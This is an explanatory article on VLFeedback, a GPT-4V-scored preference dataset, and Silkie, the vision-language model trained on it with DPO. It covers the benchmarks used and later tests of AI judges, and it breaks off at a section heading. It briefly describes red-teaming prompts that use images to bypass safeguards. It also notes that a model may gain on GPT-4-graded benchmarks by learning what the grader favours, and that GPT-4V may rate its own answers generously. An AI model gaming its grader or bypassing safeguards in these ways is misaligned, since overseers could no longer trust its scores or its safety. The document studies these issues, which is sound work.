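# VLFeedback and Silkie: AI-annotated preference data for vision-language models

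## Why vision-language models were trained on AI preferences

VLFeedback is a dataset for training vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. It holds about 82,000 instructions, most of them questions about a picture or requests to describe one. Several models answered each instruction, and GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of December 2023, presented the dataset and a model of the same name trained on GPT-4V's scores. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presented an enlarged version in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

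No person labelled any of the training data. The method therefore assumes a model that sometimes misreads pictures can still tell better answers about them from worse ones often enough for another model to learn from its judgments.

### How vision-language models hallucinate

A typical open vision-language model of 2023 joined an existing image encoder to an existing language model. In LLaVA, one of the best known, the encoder turns the picture into numerical features, and a linear layer maps them into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then answers as if the picture were part of the prompt. Developers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the combined model to answer questions by imitating example answers. LLaVA had about 150,000 example dialogues to imitate. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually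 Augmented RLHF*, contrast this with Flan, a text-only collection of more than 100 million examples.

The resulting models write fluently about images and often get them wrong. Researchers use the term hallucination for a statement that the image does not support. Li and colleagues give an example from Qwen-VL-Chat, the 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model that they later turned into Silkie. The picture shows a vase with a red flower on a wooden stool, but the model answered that there was no such vase on any of the stools. Other hallucinations add something to the scene. When Sun and colleagues showed LLaVA a picture of a parked motorcycle and asked for the rider's gender, it answered that the rider was a woman, though nobody was on the motorcycle.

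Such errors were common. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people mark the hallucinations in models' answers to 146 prompts. The annotators found at least one in 61.0% of Qwen-VL-Chat's answers and in 45.9% of GPT-4V's. Two thirds of the prompts came from a benchmark whose makers had picked questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, so the rates in ordinary use may have been lower. GPT-4V supplied every label in VLFeedback, so its hallucinations are a good reason to check those labels. The 45.9% figure is not an estimate of the labels' error rate, though, because judging an answer is a different task from writing one.

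Sun and colleagues trace the problem to two features of SFT. First, text-only GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's example dialogues from captions and object positions, without access to the pictures, and some of the examples were wrong. Second, even with perfect examples, whoever writes an answer does not know which details the model can make out in the image, so imitation teaches the model to state details it cannot see. Yu and colleagues add that SFT provides only good answers, with no bad ones marked as bad, so the model has little to learn the difference from.

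### From human to AI preferences

Preference training supplies the bad answers too. Its unit is the preference pair: two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for text models at OpenAI. Their contractors first wrote example answers for SFT. Next they ranked the model's own answers to some 33,000 prompts, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. The team then trained a reward model, a separate network that assigns a number r to an answer. For a prompt x with chosen answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, the usual training loss is

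−log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the reward of the chosen answer rises above that of the rejected one. Finally, reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards answers with high rewards. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

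The labellers are the slow and expensive part of this procedure. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaced them with a model for harmlessness labels only. The model read two answers to a harmful request and picked the one that better fitted a principle from a short written list. Labels that come from a model instead of a person are called AI feedback. The helpfulness labels still came from people. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones whose harmlessness training had relied on human labels.

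*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) extended AI feedback to the general quality of answers, and VLFeedback follows its design closely. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each of 63,967 text instructions. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave its reasons. It scored the four answers to each instruction together, which made the scores more consistent. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that a particular writing style would not always go with high quality.

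GPT-4's scores captured a good deal of human preference, but far from all of it. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone picked the answer people preferred in 66.8% of cases, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Guessing would give 50%, and the best other open reward model with results on all four datasets reached 60.1%.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used such data to train a 7-billion-parameter model. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they took the answer with the highest average score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It scored 7.34 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that was trained with human feedback. But GPT-4 also grades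 MT-Bench, so part of the gain could come from learning to produce the kind of answers GPT-4 scores highly. The same concern applies to any model whose training labels and benchmark grades come from one source.

### Human-labelled image data in 2023

Using this method for images required an AI judge that accepted image input. In September 2023, Sun and colleagues noted that the public interface to GPT-4 still accepted only text. Teams that wanted preference data about images had to hire people to provide it, and two did so that year.

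Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 human comparisons for $3,000 and used them to train LLaVA-RLHF. Crowdworkers saw an image, a conversation and two candidate replies, and had to choose the reply with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the two were tied. The reward model, which started from the same weights as the model in training, was poor at interpreting images and sometimes missed hallucinations. In the 7-billion-parameter version, ordinary training with human preferences made answers longer and left the score on the team's hallucination benchmark at 1.8 out of 6, the same as after supervised fine-tuning. The score rose to 2.1 after the team gave the reward model human-written descriptions of the images and added penalties for wrong answers and for length.

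Yu and colleagues doubted the value of ranking whole answers. Long answers about an image tend to be right in some places and wrong in others, and annotators disagree about which is better overall. The researchers divided the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into three components: the quality people care about, shallow features that happen to go with it (such as certain words), and random variation in phrasing. A model can learn the shallow features by mistake, and the random variation means it needs more data. To keep both small, annotators rewrote only the false segments of an answer, an average of 2.65 segments in a 64-word text. The corrected text became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%.

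With 1,400 such corrections and some changes to the earlier training, the share of answers containing any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5% in the team's human evaluation. The dataset, RLHF-V, later grew to 5,700 items, according to *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023).

VLFeedback instead scores whole answers from different models, so a chosen and a rejected answer may differ in length, tone and many other ways besides accuracy. If Yu and colleagues are right, such data should be less efficient per item and more likely to teach superficial habits. A larger dataset can make up for the inefficiency, but it doesn't correct a bias that runs through all the labels.

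### The gap and the two papers

Li and colleagues thought the human-labelled sets were too small and covered little besides hallucination. A model can hallucinate less but get worse at other tasks, and Sun and colleagues had reported a slight loss of general ability in their smaller model. A broader set of human labels would have been expensive. Li and colleagues put the cost of annotation with GPT-4V at $0.004 per instruction, against $0.50 per item for LLaVA-RLHF's human labels (the $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons works out at $0.30). GPT-4V was far cheaper by either figure, which made it practical to collect scores for helpfulness and ethics as well as for faithfulness to the image.

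The 2023 preprint described 80,258 instructions and listed the lack of safety data as a main limitation. Few of the instructions invited a harmful answer, so the ethics scores differed little between responses. The 2024 paper added 2,127 red-teaming instructions, which are prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, bringing the total to 82,385. The added instructions cover political and racial bias, solving CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) and using an image to bypass a model's safeguards.

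The second paper also tested the method more rigorously. It made a new comparison between GPT-4V and human judges, using 200 pairs of answers from the general data and 200 from the red-teaming data, whereas the preprint had used 100 pairs in all. It added an imitation baseline, in which Qwen-VL-Chat learned to copy GPT-4V's answers from VLFeedback, to test whether the comparisons between answers contributed anything beyond exposure to a stronger model's writing. It also tested scaling by training on different fractions of the data, added benchmarks for mathematics, college-level knowledge and safety, and repeated the training on a second model family, LLaVA-Next.

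The data, code and model weights are public, but only for research use. The project page, *VLFeedback and Silkie*, lists the dataset under the CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, which forbids commercial use, and limits any model trained on the data to research. Users must also follow the terms of Qwen-VL and GPT-4.

In February 2025, *MM-RLHF* still found that leading vision-language models seldom went through a rigorous alignment stage after SFT, and it returned to using human annotators.

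### What the benchmarks measure

Most of the evidence on whether this kind of training works comes from five benchmarks. Three of them are *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) and MMHal-Bench (Sun and colleagues).

| Benchmark | What it measures | Who or what grades |
|---|---|---|
| MME | Perception (up to 2,000 points) and cognition (up to 800), through yes-or-no questions | A script that counts correct answers |
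| MMHal-Bench | Hallucination in open answers to 96 questions | GPT-4, from 0 to 6, with a human-written answer for reference |
| MM-Vet | Combined visual skills, through 218 open-ended questions | GPT-4, from 0 to 1, with a reference answer |
| POPE | Whether a model correctly confirms or denies that a named object is in the image | A count of correct yes-or-no answers |
| CHAIR | How often descriptions mention objects that are not there (lower is better) | A comparison with lists of the objects in each image |

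MME uses yes-or-no questions, so its scores don't depend on a judge's taste. Each image comes with one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, and the scoring rewards getting both right, so a model that always answers yes gains little. However, MME doesn't test longer answers. POPE and CHAIR are similarly objective and narrow. POPE can detect errors like Qwen-VL-Chat's false statement that there was no vase, but CHAIR would miss this one because it counts only invented objects.

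GPT-4's grades on MMHal-Bench warrant more caution. GPT-4 grades from text alone, without the image. In a check on two models, Sun and colleagues report that it agreed with people in 94% of cases about whether an answer contained a hallucination. But Yu and colleagues found it unreliable for this because the written notes on each image are incomplete, so they used human graders. Short or evasive answers can also score well, as the benchmark's makers acknowledge. Small differences between models mean little because the benchmark has 96 questions, and changing one answer's grade from 0 to 6 shifts the average by 0.06.

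All the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have superseded them. By August 2024, OpenAI's next model, GPT-4o, had overtaken GPT-4V, scoring 71.0 to its 66.3 on *MM-Vet v2* (2024), a harder successor to MM-Vet. The benchmarks have stayed in use longer. *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still used MME, POPE and MMHal-Bench in November 2026.

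## How the answers were collected and scored by GPT-4V

### Instructions and models

Li and colleagues took VLFeedback's instructions from ten existing datasets, which supplied about 67,000 different images. Just over half of the instructions come from LLaVA (19,614) and the larger SVIT (22,823). A language model wrote both sets without seeing the pictures. LLaVAR, a set about text-rich images such as documents and logos, contributed 17%. LRV, which aims to make models more robust, contributed 15%, and two medical sets, LLaVAMed and PMC-VQA, together contributed 10%. The remaining four are small: ComVint, which has deliberately misleading questions (2,384), the red-teaming set RTVLM (2,127), a sample of standard academic tasks from M3IT (687), and PCA-EVAL, about decisions an agent must make based on what it sees (398).

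Twelve models supplied the answers. Eleven were open models with roughly 6 to 13 billion parameters: two versions each of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-RLHF and InstructBLIP, plus Qwen-VL-Chat, IDEFICS, Fuyu-8B, VisualGLM and MMICL. The twelfth was GPT-4V itself. For each instruction, the researchers drew at least four models at random (exactly four in the preprint) and collected one answer from each. If every model had the same chance of being drawn, about a third of the instructions have an answer from GPT-4V, and about one in six preference pairs includes one.

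### The scoring call

GPT-4V received each instruction in a single request, along with the image, four answers and a written guide. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 on three aspects and gave a short reason for every score.

| Aspect | What GPT-4V had to check | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Whether the answer addresses the request, follows its instructions and adds useful insight or context | Irrelevant or no help | Very helpful, improves understanding of the image |
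| Visual faithfulness | Whether the statements match the image | Significantly inaccurate | Accurate throughout |
| Ethical considerations | Safety, privacy, fairness and harmfulness, including warnings on sensitive topics such as medical images | Highly unsafe, unfair or harmful, or violates privacy | Safe, fair and harmless, respects privacy |

The guide leaves the annotator to decide between a faithfulness score of 2, for answers with "some inaccuracies or minor deviations", and a 3, which allows "subtle inaccuracies", though the boundary isn't obvious. The helpfulness guide explicitly rewards additional context, which gives longer answers an advantage as long as GPT-4V judges them accurate. Neither paper reports shuffling the order of the answers or scoring them more than once, which are common precautions because AI judges can favour an answer for its position.

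Putting everything into one request kept the cost to about $0.0003 per aspect per answer, or $0.004 per instruction, and scoring the whole dataset cost about $330. Li and colleagues say this is roughly 1/45 of the cost of human annotation but don't show how they calculated that figure. Their own price of $0.50 for a human label implies 1/125, and Sun and colleagues' reported spending implies 1/75. These ratios also don't compare equal amounts of annotation, because each human label covered one comparison between two answers, while each GPT-4V request scored four answers, enough for six comparisons.

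### From scores to preference pairs

DPO needs pairs, so the researchers averaged the three scores of each answer into one number,

s = (helpfulness + faithfulness + ethics) / 3,

and compared every answer to an instruction with every other. K answers give K(K−1)/2 pairs, or six pairs for four answers. The answer with the higher average became the chosen one, and the researchers discarded ties. Ties are common because the average of three whole-number scores can take only 13 values. Four answers to each of 82,385 instructions would give 494,310 pairs, and the paper reports 399,400, so ties probably removed about a fifth.

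Averaging lets a high score on one aspect make up for a low score on another. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and another scores 3, 4 and 5. Their averages are 4.33 and 4.0, so a model trained on this pair learns to prefer the answer that GPT-4V rated less faithful. The conversion also discards the size of the difference, so a lead of a third of a point produces the same label as a lead of four points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simple averaging may not be the best way to combine the aspects.

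The ethics scores vary too little to affect most rankings, with ten of the 12 models averaging 4.47 or more. Most rankings therefore depend on helpfulness and faithfulness, whose scores tend to rise and fall together. The two scores have similar distributions, and each model's averages on them differ by less than 0.3. The researchers suspect that GPT-4V's judgment of an answer's helpfulness influenced its faithfulness score. Some correlation is expected, because accurate answers are also more helpful. But if the researchers are right, the faithfulness score partly measures something other than agreement with the image, and cases like the worked example are rarer in the data than they would be if the two qualities were scored independently.

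### Agreement with people

For the preprint, Li and colleagues checked GPT-4V's labels by giving three people the same guide and asking them to choose the better of two answers overall. For the 2024 paper, six volunteers in two groups did the same with larger samples, and Li and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with each other. The margins below are approximate 95% sampling errors for agreement with GPT-4V, calculated as if each comparison were independent.

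| Data | Comparisons | People and GPT-4V agree | People agree with each other | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 2023 | 100 | 83.1% | Not reported | ±7 points |
| General, 2024 | 200 | 76% | 76% | ±6 points |
| Red-teaming, 2024 | 200 | 71% | 69% | ±6 points |

The drop from 83.1% to 76% and the two-point difference on the red-teaming data could both be random variation. All three rates are well above what guessing would produce, so GPT-4V's judgments reflect much of what people prefer. On this evidence, GPT-4V can replace a human annotator about as well as another human can.

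The rate at which annotators agree can differ from the rate at which they are right, as a rough calculation shows. If each pair has a correct label, each person finds it with probability p, and errors are independent, then two people agree with probability p² + (1−p)². Agreement of 76% implies that p is about 0.86. GPT-4V agrees with people equally often, so under the same assumptions it would also be right about 86% of the time, and about 56,000 of the 399,400 pairs would have the wrong label.

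The assumption of independent errors is probably too generous. If people and GPT-4V both favor detailed answers without checking the details carefully, they will agree on wrong labels and the true error rate will be higher. The volunteers also judged overall quality, so the test is weak evidence about the faithfulness scores in particular. Even at equal agreement rates, errors that come from a single annotator's habits do more harm than errors spread across many annotators, which partly cancel out.

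### Two published mistakes

Both papers show two cases in which all the human annotators disagreed with GPT-4V. One involves a question from LRV about whether a white-framed analog clock hangs on the wall. The answer GPT-4V rejected correctly said yes and gave the clock's position. GPT-4V missed the clock and gave this answer 5 for helpfulness, 5 for ethics and 1 for faithfulness, an average of 3.67. It gave the answer that said there was no clock 5 on all three.

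Training on this pair pushes a model towards denying things that are in the picture. The chosen answer opens with "There is no existence of", the same odd phrase as in Qwen-VL-Chat's false denial of the vase with the red flower. The papers don't say which model wrote the chosen answer.

In the other case, from SVIT, the prompt asks for the main objects in a picture of cattle in a barn. The chosen answer runs to more than 200 words and breaks off mid-sentence. It describes the picture as black and white, speculates about more cattle behind the windows and mentions tags on the cows' ears. GPT-4V recognised that the picture was in colour and that some details were speculative, but it accepted the ear tags, which the human annotators considered invented. It scored the answer 4 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, an average of 4.0. The 17-word rejected answer describes a cow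 and a calf in a barn. GPT-4V judged that there was no calf and scored the answer 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.33.

A different formula for combining the scores would not have corrected either label, because GPT-4V misread the pictures and scored the wrong answer higher on faithfulness as well. Li and colleagues note that GPT-4V also scored helpfulness inconsistently. It took points off the cow answer for a supposed factual error but gave the clock answer all five despite one. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, which don't show how often such errors occur.

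### GPT-4V's scores for its own answers

GPT-4V gave its own answers an average score of 4.70. The next best model in the 2024 paper, LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged 3.95, and Qwen-VL-Chat averaged 3.90. Li and colleagues concede that the lead may partly reflect GPT-4V's role as annotator and its preference for detailed answers. Part of the lead must be real, because human annotators in a study by Yu and colleagues also found fewer hallucinations in GPT-4V's answers than in Qwen-VL-Chat's. Separating the real difference from the annotator's bias would take a second annotator, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. They also list as a limitation that GPT-4V may favour "verbose yet inaccurate responses", a description that fits the cow answer. They did train control models on two crude rules, "the longest answer wins" and "GPT-4V's answer wins", to check whether the scores reflect anything more.

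LLaVA-1.5-13B's average score fell from 3.98 in the preprint to 3.06 in the 2024 paper, with drops in all three aspects. This moved it from second place to tenth, behind the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model. No other model's average moved by more than 0.14. The new red-teaming instructions are too few to account for the fall. With four of the 12 models drawn evenly for each instruction, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered around 27,000 of the original instructions. Even if it had answered all 2,127 new ones and scored 1 on everything, its average would have fallen only to about 3.8. Either its answers or their scores must have changed in some other way between the versions, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention such a change.

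### Later tests of AI judges

Lei Li, who led the work on VLFeedback, also led one of the first systematic tests of vision-language models as judges. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on picking the better answer in 1,250 pairs of answers, with labels that people had checked. GPT-4V wasn't included, but its successor GPT-4o chose correctly in 65.8% of cases, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in 67.2%. On the 183 general pairs, which came from VLFeedback and a set of human preferences called WildVision, GPT-4o got 49.1%, no better than guessing.

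These figures overstate the error rate on ordinary data because, for the general and hallucination pairs, the researchers kept only those that four small models had all misjudged. On randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95%.

Many of those failures, like the wall clock, concern whether an object is present, as do more than half of the errors that the researchers tagged in the answers. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the pairs with such errors, whereas the average error rate on reasoning tasks was 41.8%. On *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a set of 5,211 expert-labelled items, the best judges reached 72% accuracy, but most models struggled with reasoning and safety. The weakness on safety is a reason for caution about VLFeedback's red-teaming labels.

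Training a model specifically to judge helps. *VL-RewardBench* tested LLaVA-Critic, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, which beat the untrained model by 14.7 points when scoring answers one at a time and by 9.2 when comparing them directly. Scoring one at a time worked better for hallucinations, and direct comparison for reasoning. A reward model of the same size, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), matched GPT-4o's 65.8% on the benchmark. By March 2026, *MJ1* (2026) had reached 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. However, that benchmark mostly tests how well models judge generated or edited images, so the score is weaker evidence of how well MJ1 judges written answers.

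A more recent paper, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that judges often fail to use what they can see in an image. When the researchers removed the image from the judge's input, GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark fell only from 66.5% to 65.5%. GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where people had preferred the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or context, but on only 26.3% of the pairs where they hadn't. Length explains only part of this gap, which shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points when the answers were nearly equal in length. The judges could often answer the question correctly when asked it directly.

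The cow example shows the same pattern, and the quality that misleads judges counts in an answer's favor under VLFeedback's helpfulness guide. Zou and colleagues had some success with a different procedure, in which the judge first corrects both answers against the image and merges them into a reference, then compares the originals with it. This required an extra model call and raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8%, but a gap of 44.8 points remained between the two kinds of pair.

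Explanations can still mislead newer judges. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question and a single answer to accept or reject, with or without an explanation supporting the answer. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with an ordinary one. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 35.4% to 27.1% on questions it had answered correctly when allowed extended thinking. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, rejecting more wrong answers with an explanation than without.

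Explanations also made judges reject fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. To find out whether the judges had become more discerning or merely more lenient, the researchers used two quantities from signal detection theory. If C is the share of wrong answers a judge rejects, I the share of correct answers it rejects, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

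d′ = z(C) − z(I) and c = ½ [z(C) + z(I)].

The value d′ measures how well the judge separates wrong answers from correct ones, and a lower c means the judge accepts more answers of both kinds. Ordinary explanations lowered c by 0.39 on average but did not clearly change d′, so the judges became more lenient. In a dataset like VLFeedback, where short answers are compared with elaborate ones, this would favour answers that include explanations, whether or not they are correct.

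Other results are more favourable. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four judges from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families agreed closely when scoring 250 model answers (Krippendorff's α was 0.867, where 1 is perfect agreement), and human ratings correlated with GPT-5-mini's judgments at 0.82. As with the volunteers who checked VLFeedback, high agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

It is also uncertain how much a judge's benchmark score matters for training. In *VL-RewardBench*, six judges each picked the best of eight answers to college-level questions, and those with higher benchmark accuracy tended to produce larger gains, with a correlation above 0.9. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found otherwise for a simpler kind of judge. They trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen model to rate real captions above copies with an altered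 fact, such as a changed colour. At the largest size, it beat GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench by 6.6 points. But two such layers with similar benchmark scores differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. When they retrained the layer on a model's own answers, using automatic checks as labels, it scored lower on every reward benchmark, but the captions it selected contained fewer hallucinations.

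## How Silkie was trained and what it gained

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on GPT-4V's labels with DPO, which replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning with a single loss. The loss depends on the probabilities the language model itself gives to the chosen and rejected answers.

### The DPO loss

For a prompt x (here an image as well as text), a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

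−log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] ).

The model in training gives an answer y the probability π(y|x), and the base model, whose weights stay fixed, gives it π₀(y|x). The logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. As before, σ is the logistic function. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the base model.

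The formula comes from the reinforcement-learning objective, which is the average reward minus β times a measure of the distance between the two models' probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For any reward function r, the model that maximises this objective is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

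Both of Li and colleagues' papers omit the first logarithm from this equation. This is a misprint, because the loss they derive from it includes the logarithms. Substituting the reward into the usual reward-model loss, −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ), gives the DPO loss. The term with Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both answers.

Neither paper states the β used. This example uses β = 0.1, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues did in *MDPO* (2024), a study of DPO for vision-language models. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. If training raises the chosen answer's log-ratio to +2, making it about seven times as likely as before, and lowers the rejected answer's to −3, making it about a twentieth as likely, the difference is 5 and the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 5) = 0.474.

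Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one also differ by 5, so they give the same loss, although the chosen answer is only 37% as likely as before. The loss depends on the gap between the log-ratios and doesn't determine whether the lost probability goes to answers better or worse than these two. Wang and colleagues found that chosen answers often became less likely when they trained on image data. The loss also never reaches zero, so training can keep widening the gap even after the model has learned to tell the answers apart.

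### Training and benchmark results

To save memory, Li and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. They made three passes through the data in batches of 256 pairs, which took less than 20 hours on 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

The table compares Silkie with its base model and three control models trained from the same base. Besides the benchmarks described earlier, it includes MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images, and MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge.

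| Training | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen-VL-Chat) | 1439.1 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| DPO on GPT-4V's scores (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |
| DPO, longest answer wins | 1333.5 | 343.6 | 2.73 | 46.8 | 37.4 | 34.2 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer wins | 1210.0 | 248.6 | 2.76 | 45.9 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
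| SFT on GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 333.6 | 3.30 | 50.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 |

Silkie beat its base model on all six measures. The gains range from about 4% on MMMU to 9.5% on MME cognition. The 4.2-point gain on MM-Vet is equivalent to about nine more fully correct answers out of 218.

Li and colleagues found that Silkie's clearest improvements on MME were in reading text, recognising artworks, reasoning about code and translating. Basic skills such as recognising colours and positions improved less. This matters for hallucination because mistakes about position made up a fifth of the errors that people corrected in Yu and colleagues' data.

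MME's questions also include an instruction to answer yes or no, so a model can score higher by following that instruction more reliably, even if its visual perception has not improved.

GPT-4 models grade two of the other benchmarks, MM-Vet and MMHal-Bench. If these models share GPT-4V's bias toward certain kinds of answer, training on GPT-4V's scores could raise the grades without improving the answers. The MME gains don't depend on a judge model, so they are better evidence that the answers improved.

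### Length, authorship and imitation

The two models trained on crude rules scored below Silkie on every benchmark and below the untrained model on five of the six. GPT-4V's scores must therefore contain useful information beyond an answer's length or source.

It doesn't follow that Silkie learned nothing about length. Its answers on MMHal-Bench averaged 27.3 words, compared with 22.3 for the base model.

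Li and colleagues also found that the gap between chosen and rejected answers kept growing during training with either rule, but stabilised with the scored pairs. They attribute this stability to the quality and diversity of VLFeedback. A simpler explanation is that the model can follow a rule without exceptions ever more strongly, whereas in the scored pairs the chosen answer is sometimes the shorter one and the rejected answer is sometimes GPT-4V's. Labelling mistakes create such exceptions too, so a stable run doesn't show that the labels are good.

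The controls' scores changed considerably between the two papers. In the 2023 preprint, the model trained to prefer GPT-4V's answers scored 1460.9 on MME perception, slightly above the base model. In the 2024 paper, it scored 1210.0, a drop of 251 points, which is two and a half times Silkie's gain over the base model. Li and colleagues say that it gave detailed answers when the benchmark required a yes or no, but they don't explain why it hadn't done so in the preprint.

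Silkie's scores are identical in both papers on the four benchmarks they share, so the 2024 results probably come from the 2023 model, which predates the red-teaming data. Neither paper reports repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much the scores would vary by chance. But Silkie leads both rule-based models on every benchmark in both papers, which makes the ranking more trustworthy than the size of the lead.

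A model trained to copy GPT-4V's answers scored higher than Silkie on MME perception, MMHal-Bench and MM-Vet. On MMHal-Bench it improved on the base model by 0.41 points, three times Silkie's gain. It scored lower than Silkie on MME cognition, MathVista and MMMU, where it also fell below the base model.

GPT-4 grades two of the three benchmarks that imitation won, and it may give higher scores to answers that resemble GPT-4V's. That bias cannot explain the win on MME perception, which GPT-4 does not grade. The results also fit poorly with Sun and colleagues' argument that imitation teaches a model to state details it cannot see. The case for preference training over imitation rests on Silkie being the only one of the four trained models in the table that improved on every measure.

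SFT on ShareGPT4V, a collection of image descriptions by GPT-4V, produced smaller gains than SFT on GPT-4V's answers in VLFeedback. The model trained on ShareGPT4V scored 1527.4 on MME perception and 45.9 on MM-Vet.

Training the model to copy GPT-4V's answers raised its MME perception score to 1582.5, while using DPO to always prefer those answers lowered it to 1210.0. A likely reason is that imitation has a fixed target, whereas DPO can keep widening the gap between GPT-4V's answers and the others, exaggerating whatever sets them apart, such as their level of detail.

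Later work suggests that the information in rejected answers may matter more than the DPO loss. Zhu (2025), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, turned the mistakes in rejected answers into training data for SFT. In a controlled comparison, this method did best overall, ahead of plain SFT and three preference-training methods. Li and colleagues' imitation control used only GPT-4V's answers, so it lacked this information about mistakes.

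### Effect on hallucination

Silkie's average grade on the 96 questions in MMHal-Bench rose by only 0.13. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report hallucinations in 43% of Qwen-VL-Chat's answers and 41% of Silkie's, a difference of about two answers that could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues find the gain notable because Silkie's answers were longer, and longer answers usually contain more hallucinations.

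Object HalBench and AMBER both test whether a model's descriptions of images include things that aren't there. The last column below shows results for a model that Xiao and colleagues trained with DPO from the same base on different data.

| Measure | Qwen-VL-Chat | Silkie | DPO on rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object (%) | 36.0 | 25.3 | 14.3 |
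| Object HalBench: object mentions that are invented (%) | 21.3 | 13.9 | 8.0 |
| AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination (%) | 31.0 | 29.0 | 19.7 |
| AMBER: objects in the image that the description covers (%) | 53.2 | 55.8 | 53.2 |
| POPE, hardest questions (F1 score, higher is better) | 82.8 | 82.1 | 82.6 |

Xiao and colleagues don't say whether they ran Silkie themselves, and Wang and colleagues quote Xiao and colleagues' figures for it, so the second paper doesn't provide independent confirmation. With the 300 images that Wang and colleagues used for Object HalBench, the drop from 36.0% to 25.3% would be hard to attribute to chance. The two-point drop on AMBER, which has 1,000 images, could be chance. The POPE score fell slightly.

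A model can avoid hallucinations by describing less. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) found signs of this in another model, where DPO reduced the share of Object HalBench descriptions with invented objects from 53.0% to 37.7%. On AMBER, coverage fell from 51.7% to between 49.6% and 50.4% across the preference-trained versions. Silkie's coverage rose, so its lower hallucination rates don't come from saying less about the image.

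The model in the last column had far fewer hallucinations. For its training data, Xiao and colleagues took Qwen-VL-Chat's answers, used a second model to find the sentences with hallucinations, and had LLaVA rewrite the answers. They used the rewritten answer as the chosen one and the original as the rejected one. The result supports Yu and colleagues' view that corrections to specific errors teach faithfulness more efficiently than comparisons of whole answers. The comparison between the models isn't entirely even, because the rewritten data targeted hallucination and included many image descriptions, the task that these two benchmarks test. Silkie scored higher on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general ability, with 84.9 against 82.0.

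### The amount of data

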